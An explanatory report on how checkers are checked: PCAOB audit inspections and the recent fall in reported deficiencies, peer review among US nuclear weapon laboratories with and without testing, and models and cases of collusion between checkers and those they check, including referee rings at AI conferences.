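Gunny and Zhang, in *PCAOB Inspection Reports and Audit Quality*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared PCAOB reports and peer reviews with the quality of clients' accounts, which they judged by signs such as later restatements and profits that only just met analysts' forecasts. They found that PCAOB reports distinguished good auditors from bad ones, but found no evidence that peer reviews did.

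The findings about PCAOB reports are compatible, since a report can identify bad auditors without clients acting on it. One possible reason, suggested by Aobdia's data, is that the public report does not tell clients which other companies had bad audits. Companies audited by the larger firms became more likely to change auditor when the PCAOB criticised their own audits. Clients usually learn about those findings, often because their contracts require the auditor to tell them.

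The findings about peer reviews are harder to reconcile. The PCAOB seems to have found the reviews useful, since it apparently inspected the worst-reviewed firms first. Of the firms it inspected in 2004 that had an earlier peer review, 12% had received a modified or adverse opinion, compared with 3% in 2005 and none in the next two years. Its inspectors also reported more deficiencies at the firms with bad reviews. Lennox and Pittman cite another study, based on an insurer's records, in which such firms were more likely to overwork their staff and accept risky clients. Only about 3% of opinions were unfavourable, so Gunny and Zhang may have had too few bad reviews to detect a relationship. Peer reviewers probably identified some weak firms but openly criticised very few of them.

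### The fall in deficiencies

On 13 August 2026 the PCAOB published the results of its 2025 inspections of the six largest firms. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the figures for three years. The "Big Four" are the first four firms in the table.

| Firm | Audits with a Part I.A deficiency, 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
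| Deloitte | 12 of 56 (21%) | 9 of 63 (14%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| EY | 22 of 59 (37%) | 18 of 64 (28%) | 3 of 64 (5%) |
| KPMG | 15 of 58 (26%) | 13 of 64 (20%) | 8 of 64 (13%) |
| PwC | 10 of 57 (18%) | 10 of 64 (16%) | 6 of 64 (9%) |
| Big Four together | 59 of 230 (26%) | 50 of 255 (20%) | 20 of 256 (8%) |
| BDO | 25 of 29 (86%) | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 29 (34%) |
| Grant Thornton | 15 of 28 (54%) | 13 of 27 (48%) | 9 of 27 (33%) |

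*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), a sceptical post on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog, puts the odds that the Big Four's inspection results improved by chance between 2024 and 2025 at 1 in 14,000. The calculation treats the inspected audits as random samples, so a change in how the PCAOB chose them could still explain the improvement.

These percentages are the share of inspected audits in which the PCAOB reported deficiencies, and the Big Four's fell by 60% in a year. If inspectors looked as hard and the PCAOB reported as strictly as before, the share that were actually deficient also fell by 60%. If the audits were no better, inspectors noticed less or the board recorded less, and the 2025 reports left out 60% of the findings that the PCAOB would have reported a year earlier.

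The truth may lie between these extremes. The post calculates that the earlier trend, if continued, would have produced a rate of 14% to 17% in 2025. If audits improved by exactly that much, the combined chance of noticing and recording a deficiency must have fallen by roughly half (44% to 54%). That would amount to only 16 to 24 missing findings, or about four to six per firm.

### The case for real improvement

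The decline began before the board changed. The previous board approved the reports on the 2024 inspections, which showed a fall from 26% to 20%, and its staff published a study of the improvement. Ho and Flook add that preliminary findings in 2025 pointed to further progress. The new chair and the first of the new members took office in February 2026, after the 2025 inspections.

Firms also had good reasons to improve. EY had the worst rate of the Big Four in 2023, and it attributes its 2025 result to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. This included using AI more widely and redesigning its audits to focus on the areas that need the most judgement, according to Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements*. Deloitte also credits AI, among other things. Neither firm has shown how much of the change came from these investments, but the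 results from DeFond and Lennox and from Aobdia make it plausible that firms respond to bad reports.

Rates as low as 5% have also occurred before. In 2020, inspectors found deficiencies in 2 of the 53 Deloitte audits they reviewed. *The PCAOB Won't Be Wagging Their Disappointed Finger at Big 4 Firms This Year*, a post on the accounting trade blog Going Concern, points out that the Big Four's rates fell slowly through the 2010s before jumping in the 2020s. Some of the recent fall may therefore be a recovery from a bad period.

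The Center for Audit Quality says the results show the profession's commitment to improvement. It also warns that they may not be comparable from year to year, because inspectors choose different audits and focus on different risks. If so, the fall is weaker evidence of improvement than the Center suggests.

### The case for softer reporting

The PCAOB came under heavy political pressure while it was conducting and writing up the 2025 inspections. The House passed a bill that would have abolished it, but the Senate removed the provision. In July 2025 its chair, Erica Williams, was forced out. The SEC later replaced all but one of the board members and cut the PCAOB's budget and staff. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes that replacing board members under a new president is not unusual. But staff who fear for their jobs may be less willing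 to fight a large firm over a finding, and a smaller inspection staff may miss more problems.

Penalties fell as well. The PCAOB completed 51 disciplinary actions in 2024, with record fines of $35.7 million. In 2025 it brought 37 and imposed about half as much in fines, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader* (2026). Most of the 2025 cases were finished before Williams left. Enforcement is separate from inspection, so the decline is evidence of a more lenient regulator but not of weaker inspection reports.

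The post on the Columbia blog points out that the previous board dated all the Big Four's reports 26 February 2025. The new board dated Deloitte's and KPMG's reports 21 May 2026, PwC's 12 June and EY's 22 July. The author suspects that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings that the staff had proposed. A successful appeal to the SEC seems a less likely explanation, because the PCAOB normally publishes a redacted report while the SEC considers an appeal, and none appeared. The author also notes that a law firm told clients in July 2026 that there had never been a better time to challenge inspection findings.

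The dates are weak evidence, because a long dispute would delay a report whether the staff won or lost. Deloitte's report was among the earliest and EY's was the last, yet both firms had a rate of 5%. The new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired EY auditor, and the author wants Congress to ask whether former Big Four employees at the PCAOB and the SEC stayed out of decisions about their old firms. There is no public evidence that any of them took part in such decisions. The author concedes that the case for softer reporting is speculation built on speculation, but considers it even more speculative to attribute the whole fall to four firms improving their audits at once.

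Better auditing probably explains part of the fall, since the trend was already downward and the PCAOB's earlier criticism had changed how auditors worked. The public record does not show how much of the fall was due to better auditing.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

The comment forms and draft reports would be the most useful evidence, because they record what inspectors thought before anyone above them intervened. Suppose inspectors had proposed Part I.A findings for 55 Big Four audits in 2024 and 50 in 2025. The final reports contained 50 and 20, so most of the fall would have happened after the inspectors did their work. If they had proposed only 22 in 2025, the board would be largely cleared. The PCAOB allows firms to show this material to their clients' audit committees, and according to the post, Congress could probably demand it too.

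Fewer proposed findings could still mean that the inspectors had become less thorough. To test this, the PCAOB could give a second team a mix of audit files from 2023 and 2025 without telling them what the first inspectors had reported. If the second team found many more deficiencies than the first inspectors in the 2025 files, but not in the 2023 files, the first inspectors had noticed or reported less in 2025. This test would miss any deficiency that both teams had learned to overlook.

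A change in selection would be easier to detect if the PCAOB published separate deficiency rates for the audits it chose at random and those it chose by risk. If both rates fell sharply, a shift towards inspecting safer clients would not explain the result.

Restatements would eventually provide a measure of outcomes that does not depend on the PCAOB. But there was only one restatement among 312 inspected audits, and other recent years had single-digit numbers, so a trend would take a very long time to appear in the inspected audits alone. Researchers would have to compare restatements across all of the Big Four's clients over several years.

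### A shift towards quality control

The published rate may soon become less informative because the new board plans to inspect a firm's whole system of quality control and put less emphasis on deficiencies in particular audits. Logothetis argues that this will show whether a firm's governance, culture and monitoring consistently produce good audits. Inspectors would still review individual audits, as the law requires, and choose some at random, according to a PCAOB staff presentation.

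Focusing inspections on firms' quality controls could address causes that affect hundreds of audits at once. Aobdia found the largest improvements where inspectors had criticized a firm's quality controls as well as a particular audit. But the law keeps criticisms of quality controls secret for at least a year, and permanently if the firm fixes the problem. Unless Congress changes that rule, shifting inspectors' attention from audits to controls will also keep many of their findings from the public. Deloitte's reviewers had likewise concentrated on Andersen's controls, and approved them without opening the Enron files.

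In 2024 the board also adopted a quality-control standard, QC 1000, which required the largest firms to employ an outside expert to evaluate whether those controls worked. The new board proposed dropping this requirement in June 2026, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*. The SEC approved amendments to the standard on 2 November, and the amended standard takes effect on 15 December (Bramwell 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). If the final text follows the June proposal, the largest firms will not have to employ the outside expert, and the PCAOB's inspectors will be the main independent check on their controls.

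## How have nuclear weapon designers checked one another, with and without tests?

For four decades the United States kept two rival laboratories designing nuclear warheads, and settled many of their arguments by test-exploding the designs. Since 1992 the laboratories have had to rely on reviews and computer simulations instead. Reviewers have caught errors, including one that in-house reviewers had missed. Nobody knows what share of errors reviewers miss, because test explosions no longer reveal them.

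The president, Congress and the armed forces depend on the work of nuclear weapon designers but can't judge it. Most of the evidence is secret, and nobody wants to use a warhead in war to find out whether it works.

### A second laboratory

Los Alamos, the laboratory in New Mexico that built the first atomic bombs, had some internal competition from the start, since its scientists pursued two bomb designs in parallel during the Second World War. In 1952 the government opened a second design laboratory at Livermore, California. The physicist Edward Teller and others believed that Los Alamos was doing too little to develop a hydrogen bomb, which Los Alamos denied. A second laboratory would also give Los Alamos competition and reduce the risk of groupthink or blind spots among designers, according to the National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories*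 (2015). (The NNSA, or National Nuclear Security Administration, is the agency that oversees the laboratories.)

Livermore's task was to pursue designs unlike those of Los Alamos. Its first few failed when tested in 1953 and 1954, but by 1955 its designs had begun to work. Los Alamos also had unexpected results, such as the Castle Bravo test of 1954, which released more than twice the predicted energy. A third laboratory, Sandia, designed the non-nuclear parts of each warhead, such as its electronics. It opened a branch at Livermore in 1956 so that each rival had an engineering partner nearby.

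### Design competitions

The two laboratories held more than 50 formal competitions during the Cold War. The Department of Defense set the requirements for a new warhead in order of priority, with safety first, size and weight second, and reliability fourth, as Miller, Brown and Alonso explained in *Report to Congress on Stockpile Reliability* (1987). A full competition ran from design through engineering and construction to testing a prototype, but building a prototype every time would have cost too much. The winning design could then go into production. When a test gave disappointing results, all three laboratories received them and looked for the flaw.

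The National Academies credit these contests with making warheads safer and much smaller and lighter. In the competition to design the W88, for example, both laboratories made the warhead notably smaller.

Competition did not stop the laboratories from supplying more than the country needed. Fetter (1992), in *Reasons for Nuclear Testing*, argued that nearly all the weapon systems deployed over the previous two decades could have used existing warheads. Instead, nearly every system got its own design, which took at least six tests to develop. If Fetter was right, this resembles the overtreatment that economists find in medicine and car repair, since the experts who advised the military on what it needed also did the work. But the military encouraged new designs by asking for compact warheads, and did not list durability among its requirements until 1982.

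### The test as final judge

The United States carried out 1,032 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992. Tests quickly showed designers how their weapons performed, without depending on any colleague's opinion. Referees and auditors seldom get such feedback. Because designers could test, the laboratories reviewed each other's work less often and less formally than they do now. They were most likely to review it after a test had failed.

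Even a series of successful tests was limited evidence that a weapon was reliable. Miller and colleagues report that most designs went through fewer than ten tests in a working life of 20 years. If one warhead in ten would fail, ten tests would all succeed 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Also, only a small fraction of the designs tested were identical to those that entered the stockpile, according to the National Academy of Sciences' *Technical Issues Related to the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2002).

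George Miller, the lead author of the 1987 report and later Livermore's director, writes in *Stockpile Stewardship and Nuclear Testing* (2025) that scientists could infer from a test how much energy a device had released but rarely why it had behaved as it did. He describes a puzzle dating from the 1960s, when simulations of past tests seemed to violate the conservation of energy. The laboratories solved it only after testing had ended. Until then, designers had to adjust their simulations to fit individual tests, and sometimes needed different adjustments for similar devices.

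### The X-ray laser

In the 1980s, as part of President Reagan's missile defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, Livermore worked on a laser that would use the energy of a nuclear explosion to destroy enemy missiles in flight. Livermore had developed the idea and carried out preliminary tests when Los Alamos showed that it was infeasible. The tests alone had not settled the question. It took a rival laboratory that had the skill to analyse the concept and no programme of its own to protect.

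Livermore had money at stake. Miller and colleagues told Congress in 1987 that most of the recent increase in the laboratory's test funding had gone to weapons of this general type. They defended the research mainly as a way to learn what the Soviet Union might be able to build. That purpose was reasonable even if the United States never deployed such a weapon, but it also gave the laboratory a reason to continue after the original idea no longer looked promising.

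A rival's criticism can be wrong. According to the Washington Monthly, Livermore scientists reviewed Los Alamos's design for the W88 at the end of the Cold War, wrongly concluded that it was unsafe and advised against building it. Los Alamos took this as an insult. As with the audit firms' peer reviews, an outsider could not easily tell whether a competitor had examined the work more closely or exaggerated its faults.

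### Two reports to Congress

In March 1987 six members of Congress asked Livermore to let one of its physicists, Ray Kidder, study whether the country needed nuclear tests to keep its warheads reliable. They wanted to know whether past problems had shown that only tests could identify or correct such faults, or whether it would be enough to inspect warheads, test them without a nuclear explosion, and rebuild them when they aged. Kidder was a veteran designer and the laboratory's one public dissenter on testing, according to Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who began studying Livermore's scientists that year and later wrote about them in *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works* (Institute for Advanced Study). Livermore's director agreed, but said that Miller, who ran its defence work, would write a separate report.

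Miller and colleagues answered that tests were essential. A third of the designs that had entered the stockpile since 1958 had later needed nuclear tests to resolve problems. In three-quarters of these cases, testing had revealed the problem. In every case, designers had believed that the weapon was reliable and adequately tested when it entered the stockpile. If these figures are right, about a quarter of all the designs (¾ × ⅓) had a problem that only testing revealed.

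The report listed several causes, including ageing and gaps in the designers' understanding of the physics. Two fairly recent warheads had released less energy than experienced designers predicted, and the laboratory still could not explain why. Miller and his co-authors conceded that designers had fixed most stockpile problems without a nuclear test, but argued that this was possible only because testing had formed the designers' judgement. They thought this judgement could fade in as little as three to five years without tests, as they said it had during the testing pause of 1958 to 1961.

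Kidder's report, which appeared the same month as Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Maintaining the US stockpile of nuclear weapons*, examined 14 designs that supporters of testing often cited. It concluded that their problems had "little if any relevance" to the stockpile of 1987. Kidder thought the existing weapons deserved high confidence and that the country could rebuild them without a nuclear test to prove that they worked. Livermore's earlier *Stockpile reliability and nuclear test bans* had argued that three older designs entered the stockpile without adequate testing. Miller and his co-authors replied that no weapon is ever "thoroughly tested", because nobody can afford to test it under all possible conditions.

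Fetter later supported Kidder's position in more detail. Two-thirds of the problems were design errors, and the laboratories had found and resolved all of these within four years of first production. Most of the affected warheads dated from the late 1950s. In some cases a test had shown that a suspected problem did not exist, and in many others a test was merely cheaper or more convenient than the alternatives.

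Fetter also wrote that a nuclear test had discovered a problem in a stockpiled weapon only once, which seems to conflict with Livermore's three-quarters. They may have been counting different things. If inspectors noticed a change in a component and a test then showed that the warhead no longer worked properly, Livermore could count the problem as one revealed by testing, while Fetter could exclude it because people already suspected it. Outsiders cannot tell how far this explains the difference without the classified records.

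A scientific committee spent many days at both laboratories and supported Livermore's position. But the committee advised the president of the University of California, which ran both, so it was not disinterested. Livermore also had an interest in the answer, since its main product, as Gusterson puts it, was nuclear tests.

The dispute reveals more about expert confidence than about the need for tests. If the laboratory's figures were right, designers had been too confident about roughly one design in three. Miller and his co-authors used this record to argue for more testing, but it also gave Congress a reason to discount assurances from the same group of experts. Kidder could reply that designers had learned from their early mistakes, which the age of most of the troubled warheads supports but the two recent shortfalls do not. A member of Congress could have learned little by asking how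 sure each side was, because experts at the same laboratory had confidently reached opposite conclusions.

Fetter distinguished reliability, which is whether the weapons would work, from confidence, which is whether the people responsible for them believe they would. Ending tests could leave confidence too low or too high. Designers might lose faith in reliable weapons, or they might grow surer of their theories because no experiment could prove them wrong, especially if the colleagues who most valued experimental proof left the laboratories.

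### The end of testing

In 1992 President George H. W. Bush reluctantly signed a law that began a moratorium on tests but still allowed up to 15 more, to prepare the stockpile for a permanent ban. In May 1993 the energy secretary, Hazel O'Leary, called the laboratories' directors to a two-day meeting to argue for these tests. To their dismay, she also invited Kidder and two other physicists who favoured a ban, and listened to the two sides argue.

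Gusterson interviewed ten people who attended the meeting. Their accounts differed, but all agreed that it went badly for the directors. On the second afternoon, one director said that the laboratories could keep the weapons reliable without tests if they received the same resources as before. Like Goldman's layperson, O'Leary had to choose between disagreeing experts, and she had found a way to make them answer each other. The director's offer suggests that the technical judgement was hard to separate from the budget.

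The stockpile stewardship programme that followed paid for powerful computers, large lasers and experiments that stop short of a nuclear explosion. Its budget began at $4.5 billion a year and later passed $8 billion. Livermore had insisted that tests were essential, but within a decade it said they were not.

Some outsiders doubted the new position. James Schlesinger, a former secretary of both defence and energy, said that the laboratories' own directors had reported a slow decline in confidence since 1992, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine in 2000. The National Academy of Sciences was more optimistic, judging in a 2002 report that the country could maintain confidence in its weapons under a test ban if the laboratories had adequate resources, according to extracts published by the Acronym Institute.

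Kidder disagreed with the laboratories again after they accepted the end of testing. In a 1997 *Nature* article, listed in the Federation of American Scientists' *Reports by Ray Kidder*, he argued that the government should rebuild proven weapons when necessary. Under stewardship, designers would instead refurbish the weapons and judge whether each change was safe. Rebuilding would have left less to the designers' judgement, but Miller and his co-authors had argued in 1987 that exact copies were impossible because materials change, suppliers close and written specifications always leave something out.

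### Reviews in place of tests

By 2015 each laboratory was taking part in about 800 reviews of weapons and weapons science a year, according to the National Academies. About half were entirely internal. At Los Alamos and Livermore, roughly a quarter included someone from elsewhere in the weapons complex, and another quarter included someone from outside it, such as a military customer, an academic or a British weapons scientist. The figures are rough because the laboratories counted reviews differently. Reviews ranged from casual consultations with colleagues to formal examinations, so the total does not show how closely anyone checked a particular warhead.

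Sandia can still test most of its components, and it had written rules for its reviews. Los Alamos and Livermore, which can no longer test a complete nuclear explosive, had written rules only for major reviews. For other reviews, their staff had to decide case by case when to hold one, whom to invite and what to do about the findings.

The first intensive review after the moratorium was also one of the most independent. In 1996 and 1997 two teams separately assessed the W76 warhead, one from Los Alamos and Sandia's main site in New Mexico, the other from Livermore and Sandia's branch there. Each team examined the warhead's design, test history and past inspection results, and judged whether it could still meet the military's requirements. The teams were not fully separate, because both drew mainly on Sandia's New Mexico site for component specialists. The laboratories later replaced this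 method with smaller, less formal reviews that people found less cumbersome.

Since 2003 the law has also required red teams. These include people from all three laboratories, and their job is to challenge the assumptions and conclusions of the team responsible for a weapon. They report to the laboratory's director.

In 2008 the NNSA and the directors of Los Alamos and Livermore started another system, the Independent Nuclear Weapons Assessment Process. A team at each laboratory uses that laboratory's own computer codes to model the other's weapons. If the teams get similar results from different methods and assumptions, the laboratories have more reason to trust the results, and if not, they look for the cause of the difference.

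The visiting team reports only to the director who requested the assessment. That director considers its findings and the response from the laboratory's own designers, then writes an annual letter on the condition of the weapons. Current and former directors told the National Academies' committee that the process works because nobody wins or loses. No funding depends on the result, so designers can discuss weaknesses without giving a competitor an advantage.

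The arrangement also lets the director choose which issues the other laboratory examines, so a problem that has not occurred to the director may never come up. But the director cannot replace a strict reviewer with a lenient one, as an audit firm under peer review can, because each laboratory has only one full rival in the country.

A separate panel of retired weapon designers and retired military officials advises the military commander responsible for nuclear forces. The National Academies' committee found the panel's annual review valuable, but not as technically deep as a true peer review. The commander and the three laboratory directors then give the president separate assessments, including whether the country needs to resume testing. If the directors all overlooked or played down a problem, the commander would still have the panel's advice, although some of it would come from the directors'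 former colleagues.

### An error that in-house reviewers missed

Sandia gave the committee an example of an outsider catching a mistake that in-house reviewers had missed. Sandia staff had made a mathematical error in work on a safety feature of a warhead's electronics, and the reviewer who found it came from Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment and had not worked on weapon systems. The US Air Force then made changes to reduce the problem.

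The committee described another case in which an outsider helped both design laboratories. Los Alamos and Livermore disagreed about how much the ageing of plutonium mattered, and were designing experiments to find out. Someone who had worked on nuclear fuel, but never on weapons, suggested an approach that both adopted. In each case the outsider had less experience of weapons than the people who had missed the error or the better method. The committee warned that a panel of insiders alone may be too close to a technology to recognise its subtle weaknesses.

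Internal reviewers also caught significant errors, but the faults they found were not always fixed. In one Sandia case, reviewers identified a problem but did not argue strongly enough to convince the production team to pay for a full solution. In other cases, the Air Force or Navy did not adopt the reviewers' suggestions, perhaps because of cost or other priorities.

The National Academies committee looked for cases in which peer review had failed to find a problem and found no clear examples. This is weak evidence that reviewers miss little, because an error that every reviewer missed would not appear in any list of failures. Sandia's in-house reviewers missed the mathematical error, and the committee knew about it only because a later reviewer caught it.

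The committee also found few cases in which review had led to a major change of course. It explained that the designers are good and usually get things right, and that they often discover their own mistakes while recalculating everything to prepare for a review. Both explanations are plausible, but reviewers who shared the designers' assumptions would also make few major corrections. Planting errors for reviewers to find could help distinguish these explanations, but the committee did not report any such trial.

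### The Reliable Replacement Warhead

In the mid-2000s the government asked the two laboratories to compete again, this time to design a warhead that would be easier to manufacture and that they could certify without a nuclear test. Each team criticised the other's design at a large meeting, in front of managers and officials from the Defense Department and the NNSA. The criticism led to substantive improvements in both designs.

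It also left deep resentment between the laboratories and a mistrust of the NNSA that persisted in 2015. The designers never had a proper chance to discuss one another's objections before their potential customers heard them. Congress then cancelled the programme before either team built a prototype, so nobody could check whether the designs were practical to manufacture.

The committee recommended that the laboratories review each other's designs, and have a chance to answer criticism, before they present the results to officials. This would make it easier for a designer to admit a fault. But if the laboratories settle their differences in private, officials may never learn which objections they dropped, or why. Rivalry between the laboratories has helped outsiders hear such objections. Gusterson told the Washington Monthly that the best way to hear what was wrong with a large laser project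 at Livermore was to ask people at Los Alamos.

### Would tests have found the same problems?

The committee wrote that tests would have found "few, if any" of the problems in its examples of successful peer review. This is convincing for those examples, because the mathematical error concerned electronics and nuclear tests generally involved only the explosive part of a warhead. Another success was finding a cheaper way to refurbish a bomb, which saved over $1 billion and could not have been discovered through a nuclear test.

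But the laboratories had chosen these examples to show the value of review. A fair comparison would also count the problems that a test would reveal and reviewers would miss. Figures from 1987 by Miller and his co-authors suggest that such problems once affected about a quarter of designs. Nobody has measured how common they are today, but they are probably rarer, because most of the early problems were design errors in new warheads, and since 1992 the laboratories have mainly maintained old warheads.

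Tests and reviews tend to find different kinds of fault. The two-list method described earlier therefore cannot estimate how many faults both would miss, and reviewers' success at finding one kind does not show that they can replace tests for finding the other.

### Shared codes and staff

A second opinion from the other laboratory is worth more if the two laboratories work differently. The National Academies reported in 2015 that many staff and managers were moving between laboratories, and that the Department of Energy and others were encouraging Los Alamos and Livermore to share codes and methods. Some observers feared that this would make the laboratories less independent. The National Academies committee advised the laboratory directors to watch who sat on review panels, and recommended that the laboratories keep separate design teams with different approaches.

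Successful reviews can make the laboratories more alike. Los Alamos and Livermore had long used different models of how plutonium behaves under extreme conditions. By comparing both models with the data, they resolved some long-standing disagreements and improved their understanding of plutonium. But disagreement between the models had also shown that at least one was wrong. Once the laboratories adopt the same answer, comparing their models will no longer reveal an error in it. They also check their codes against the same archive of past tests, so a gap in that archive could mislead both.

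### Judgement that nobody can write down

Reviewers who read a calculation may not be able to see all the judgement behind it. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) used designers' recollections and the history of how nuclear weapons spread to argue that designers rely heavily on tacit knowledge, which people carry with them and cannot fully express in words, equations or diagrams. They also argued that if designers stopped designing and trained no successors, the world would in an important but qualified sense have uninvented nuclear weapons, and a later generation that wanted them would partly have to reinvent them.

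Computer codes preserve some of what designers know. The Independent reported after the 1991 Gulf War that a modern American code could contain up to a million lines. But someone still has to judge when to believe the output. Gusterson recalls that in 1995 a senior designer compared novices who rely on a code to drunk drivers, who trust their own judgement when they should not.

This is a strong argument for using rival designers as checkers, since they have the experience to recognise a result that looks wrong. It also means that losing experienced designers is a problem for review as well as design. The National Academies expected that by about 2025 Los Alamos and Livermore would have no scientists or engineers left with hands-on experience of weapon design or testing. However, the British reviewer who found the error at Sandia had not worked on weapon systems, so people without the designers'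 tacit knowledge can spot at least some serious mistakes.

Designers can still learn from experiments on a smaller scale. The National Ignition Facility at Livermore, a giant laser built under the stewardship programme, compresses tiny capsules of fuel to produce nuclear fusion. Its former director predicted that by late 2012 the fusion would release more energy than the laser put in. That year the Department of Energy complained that the experiments were producing less energy than the codes had predicted, and the facility did not reach the goal until December 2022.

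Miller regards the eventual success as evidence that the stewardship approach works. It shows that the laboratory could correct its understanding. But the experts had also been too optimistic by ten years, and they found this out because they could run the experiment and see it fall short. Their public statements did not reveal how unsure some of them were. A 1997 National Academy of Sciences report said that success "appears likely", but Miller, citing a colleague, writes that the Academy privately put the odds at 50–50.

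### Overconfidence without tests

Miller was replying to the analyst Mark Schneider, who in September 2025 had called for renewed testing. Schneider argued that annual certification had become "a quasi-political exercise" and that the laboratories had developed vested interests. If so, directors might be reluctant to report a problem that cast doubt on the stewardship programme.

Miller answered that the annual assessment was rigorous. Design teams present their evidence to the directors, who also hear from a team at the other laboratory and from a red team. The outside reviewers do their own calculations, and in Miller's experience they question every assumption intensely. But Miller was a former director who had helped create the stewardship programme, and the account does not include a count of errors caught or missed.

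Miller had also changed his mind about testing. In 1987 and 1992 he told Congress that further limits on testing would be imprudent, but in November 2025 he concluded that the country did not currently need tests to maintain high confidence in its weapons. Computers had become ten million times more powerful, and designers could now match the results of many past tests with far fewer adjustments. The change carries some weight because Miller had been a leading defender of testing. But most of the programme's successes remain classified, so readers outside the laboratories have to take much of his case on trust.

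Miller considers overconfidence the main risk at the laboratories, since the people judging the weapons may not understand how much they do not know. He argues that a few demonstration tests would not help much, because they would probably succeed and could make designers even more confident. A large test programme that attempted difficult designs, and sometimes failed, would help more, but he does not think it necessary or worth the cost at present.

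Designers may soon have to rely more heavily on their judgement. According to Miller, the laboratories are beginning to consider warheads that are close to familiar designs but differ in some details from any they have tested. He recommends that the government require an extensive external review of the basis for confidence in the weapons, with access to the classified evidence. The last such review was in 1999.

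## When do checkers collude with those they check, and what prevents it?

Checkers are tempted to collude when they gain more by staying silent than by reporting and are unlikely to be caught. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers stopped factories from choosing and paying their own environmental auditors, and had other engineers repeat some of the auditors' measurements. False reports that pollution was within the legal limit fell by about 80%.

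### A model of bought silence

The economist Jean Tirole analysed collusion in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In his model, a principal, such as a regulator, employs a supervisor to watch an agent. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence that the agent wants to keep from the principal. The supervisor can hide this evidence but cannot invent any, and the agent may offer a bribe or favour for silence.

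Tirole assumed that the two could make a secret deal and rely on each other to keep it. If there is also a risk of exposure, a self-interested supervisor stays silent when

B > R + p × L

where B is the value of the bribe or favour, R is the reward for reporting, p is the chance that someone exposes the deal, and L is what the supervisor would then lose.

Suppose a report of illegal pollution would cost a factory $10,000, so the factory will pay up to that much to suppress it. The inspector gets a $2,000 bonus for reporting a violation and would lose a licence worth $30,000 if anyone discovered a bribe. If the chance of discovery is 10%, the inspector will accept any bribe above $5,000 (2,000 + 0.10 × 30,000), and the two can agree on a price. If the chance is 30%, the inspector wants more than $11,000, which the factory will not pay.

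In Tirole's model, the principal prevents collusion by paying the supervisor at least as much for evidence as the agent would pay to hide it. This makes supervision expensive, so the principal may prefer to reduce what the agent can gain from hiding evidence. Large rewards are also risky if a checker can exaggerate or invent findings, which Tirole's supervisor cannot do.

A checker can also take a bribe not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds this possibility to Tirole's model and shows that the principal can ignore it if checking is cheap and likely to produce information. Otherwise it is a serious problem. It is also probably hard to prove, because a checker who did not look files the same report as one who looked and found nothing.

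Checkers may collude in return for money or some other favour. Peers who check one another can trade leniency without stating any terms, and the favour may be returned years later. An auditor may hope to keep a client, and an inspector may hope for a job with a firm they inspect.

### Bias without a bargain

Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006) argue in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* that models of this kind miss most of the problem because they assume an auditor chooses between an honest audit and a corrupt one. Moore and his colleagues think that deliberate corruption is probably the exception, and that most auditors who favour a client sincerely believe they are being fair.

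Psychological research has found that people with a stake in a conclusion notice the evidence for it and examine the evidence against it more critically. Both professionals and laypeople do this. People are also more willing to approve someone else's biased proposal than to make one themselves, and auditors approve or reject accounts that their clients have prepared.

An auditor's small concessions to a client may grow over time. In the first year, the auditor lets the client use an accounting practice at the edge of what the rules allow. In the second, the client goes slightly further, and the auditor overlooks it because objecting would cast doubt on the earlier decision. In the third, the auditor approves a clear violation, hoping the client will fix it before the next audit. By the fourth, both are hiding what they have done. Moore and colleagues offer this as a hypothesis about how Arthur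 Andersen came to approve Enron's accounts.

A later experimental paper supports the idea that the bias is sincere. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) found that people's judgements shifted towards the side they were affiliated with. Their private judgements also shifted, even when they had clear incentives to be objective.

If bias is sincere, punishment is a weak remedy, because people who think they are honest do not expect to be exposed. Investigators are also unlikely to find an incriminating email. When the SEC held hearings in 2000 on whether consulting fees were compromising auditors, the industry replied that nobody had produced a single tainted audit. Moore and his co-authors compare this to demanding proof that smoking caused a particular smoker's lung cancer. They would rather remove the conflict of interest, or make auditors answer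 to people whose views the auditors cannot easily guess. Andersen had an internal group meant to hold its auditors to high standards, but senior managers overruled its advice on Enron.

The evidence from auditing is less clear. Studies disagree about whether consulting fees bias auditors, and Moore and colleagues concede that there is only indirect evidence that clients' power to hire and fire auditors makes audits worse. Some checkers also clearly collude knowingly.

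### Referees who traded favours

In 2021 the computer scientist Michael Littman described a group of colluding referees in Communications of the ACM. They had submitted papers to a large conference on artificial intelligence, a field where many authors at such conferences also serve as referees. The conference hid authors' names, so the members told one another their papers' titles. Conferences ask referees to bid on papers to find out which ones they are qualified to judge. Each member concealed any connection with the others and bid to review their papers, sometimes from a second account. Those who were assigned the papers wrote glowing reviews.

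Some members of these rings also lobbied the senior organisers without the other referees' knowledge, sent threatening emails to referees outside the ring, or changed their displayed names during the discussion, perhaps to avoid a reputation for supporting weak papers.

The model explains why this is tempting. An unpaid referee gains almost nothing from writing a critical report, whereas trading favourable reviews may help them secure a job or promotion. A few friendly reviews are also unlikely to attract attention among about 5,000 referees and as many as 10,000 papers at one conference. The conferences Littman described accept only 15% to 25% of submissions, so each paper that a ring gets accepted may displace a better one.

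Littman did not name the conference or report any punishment. He warned that without better investigative tools, the community might never hold colluders to account. He decided to write after learning of a junior researcher in another branch of computer science who may have killed himself rather than continue in a possible collusion ring.

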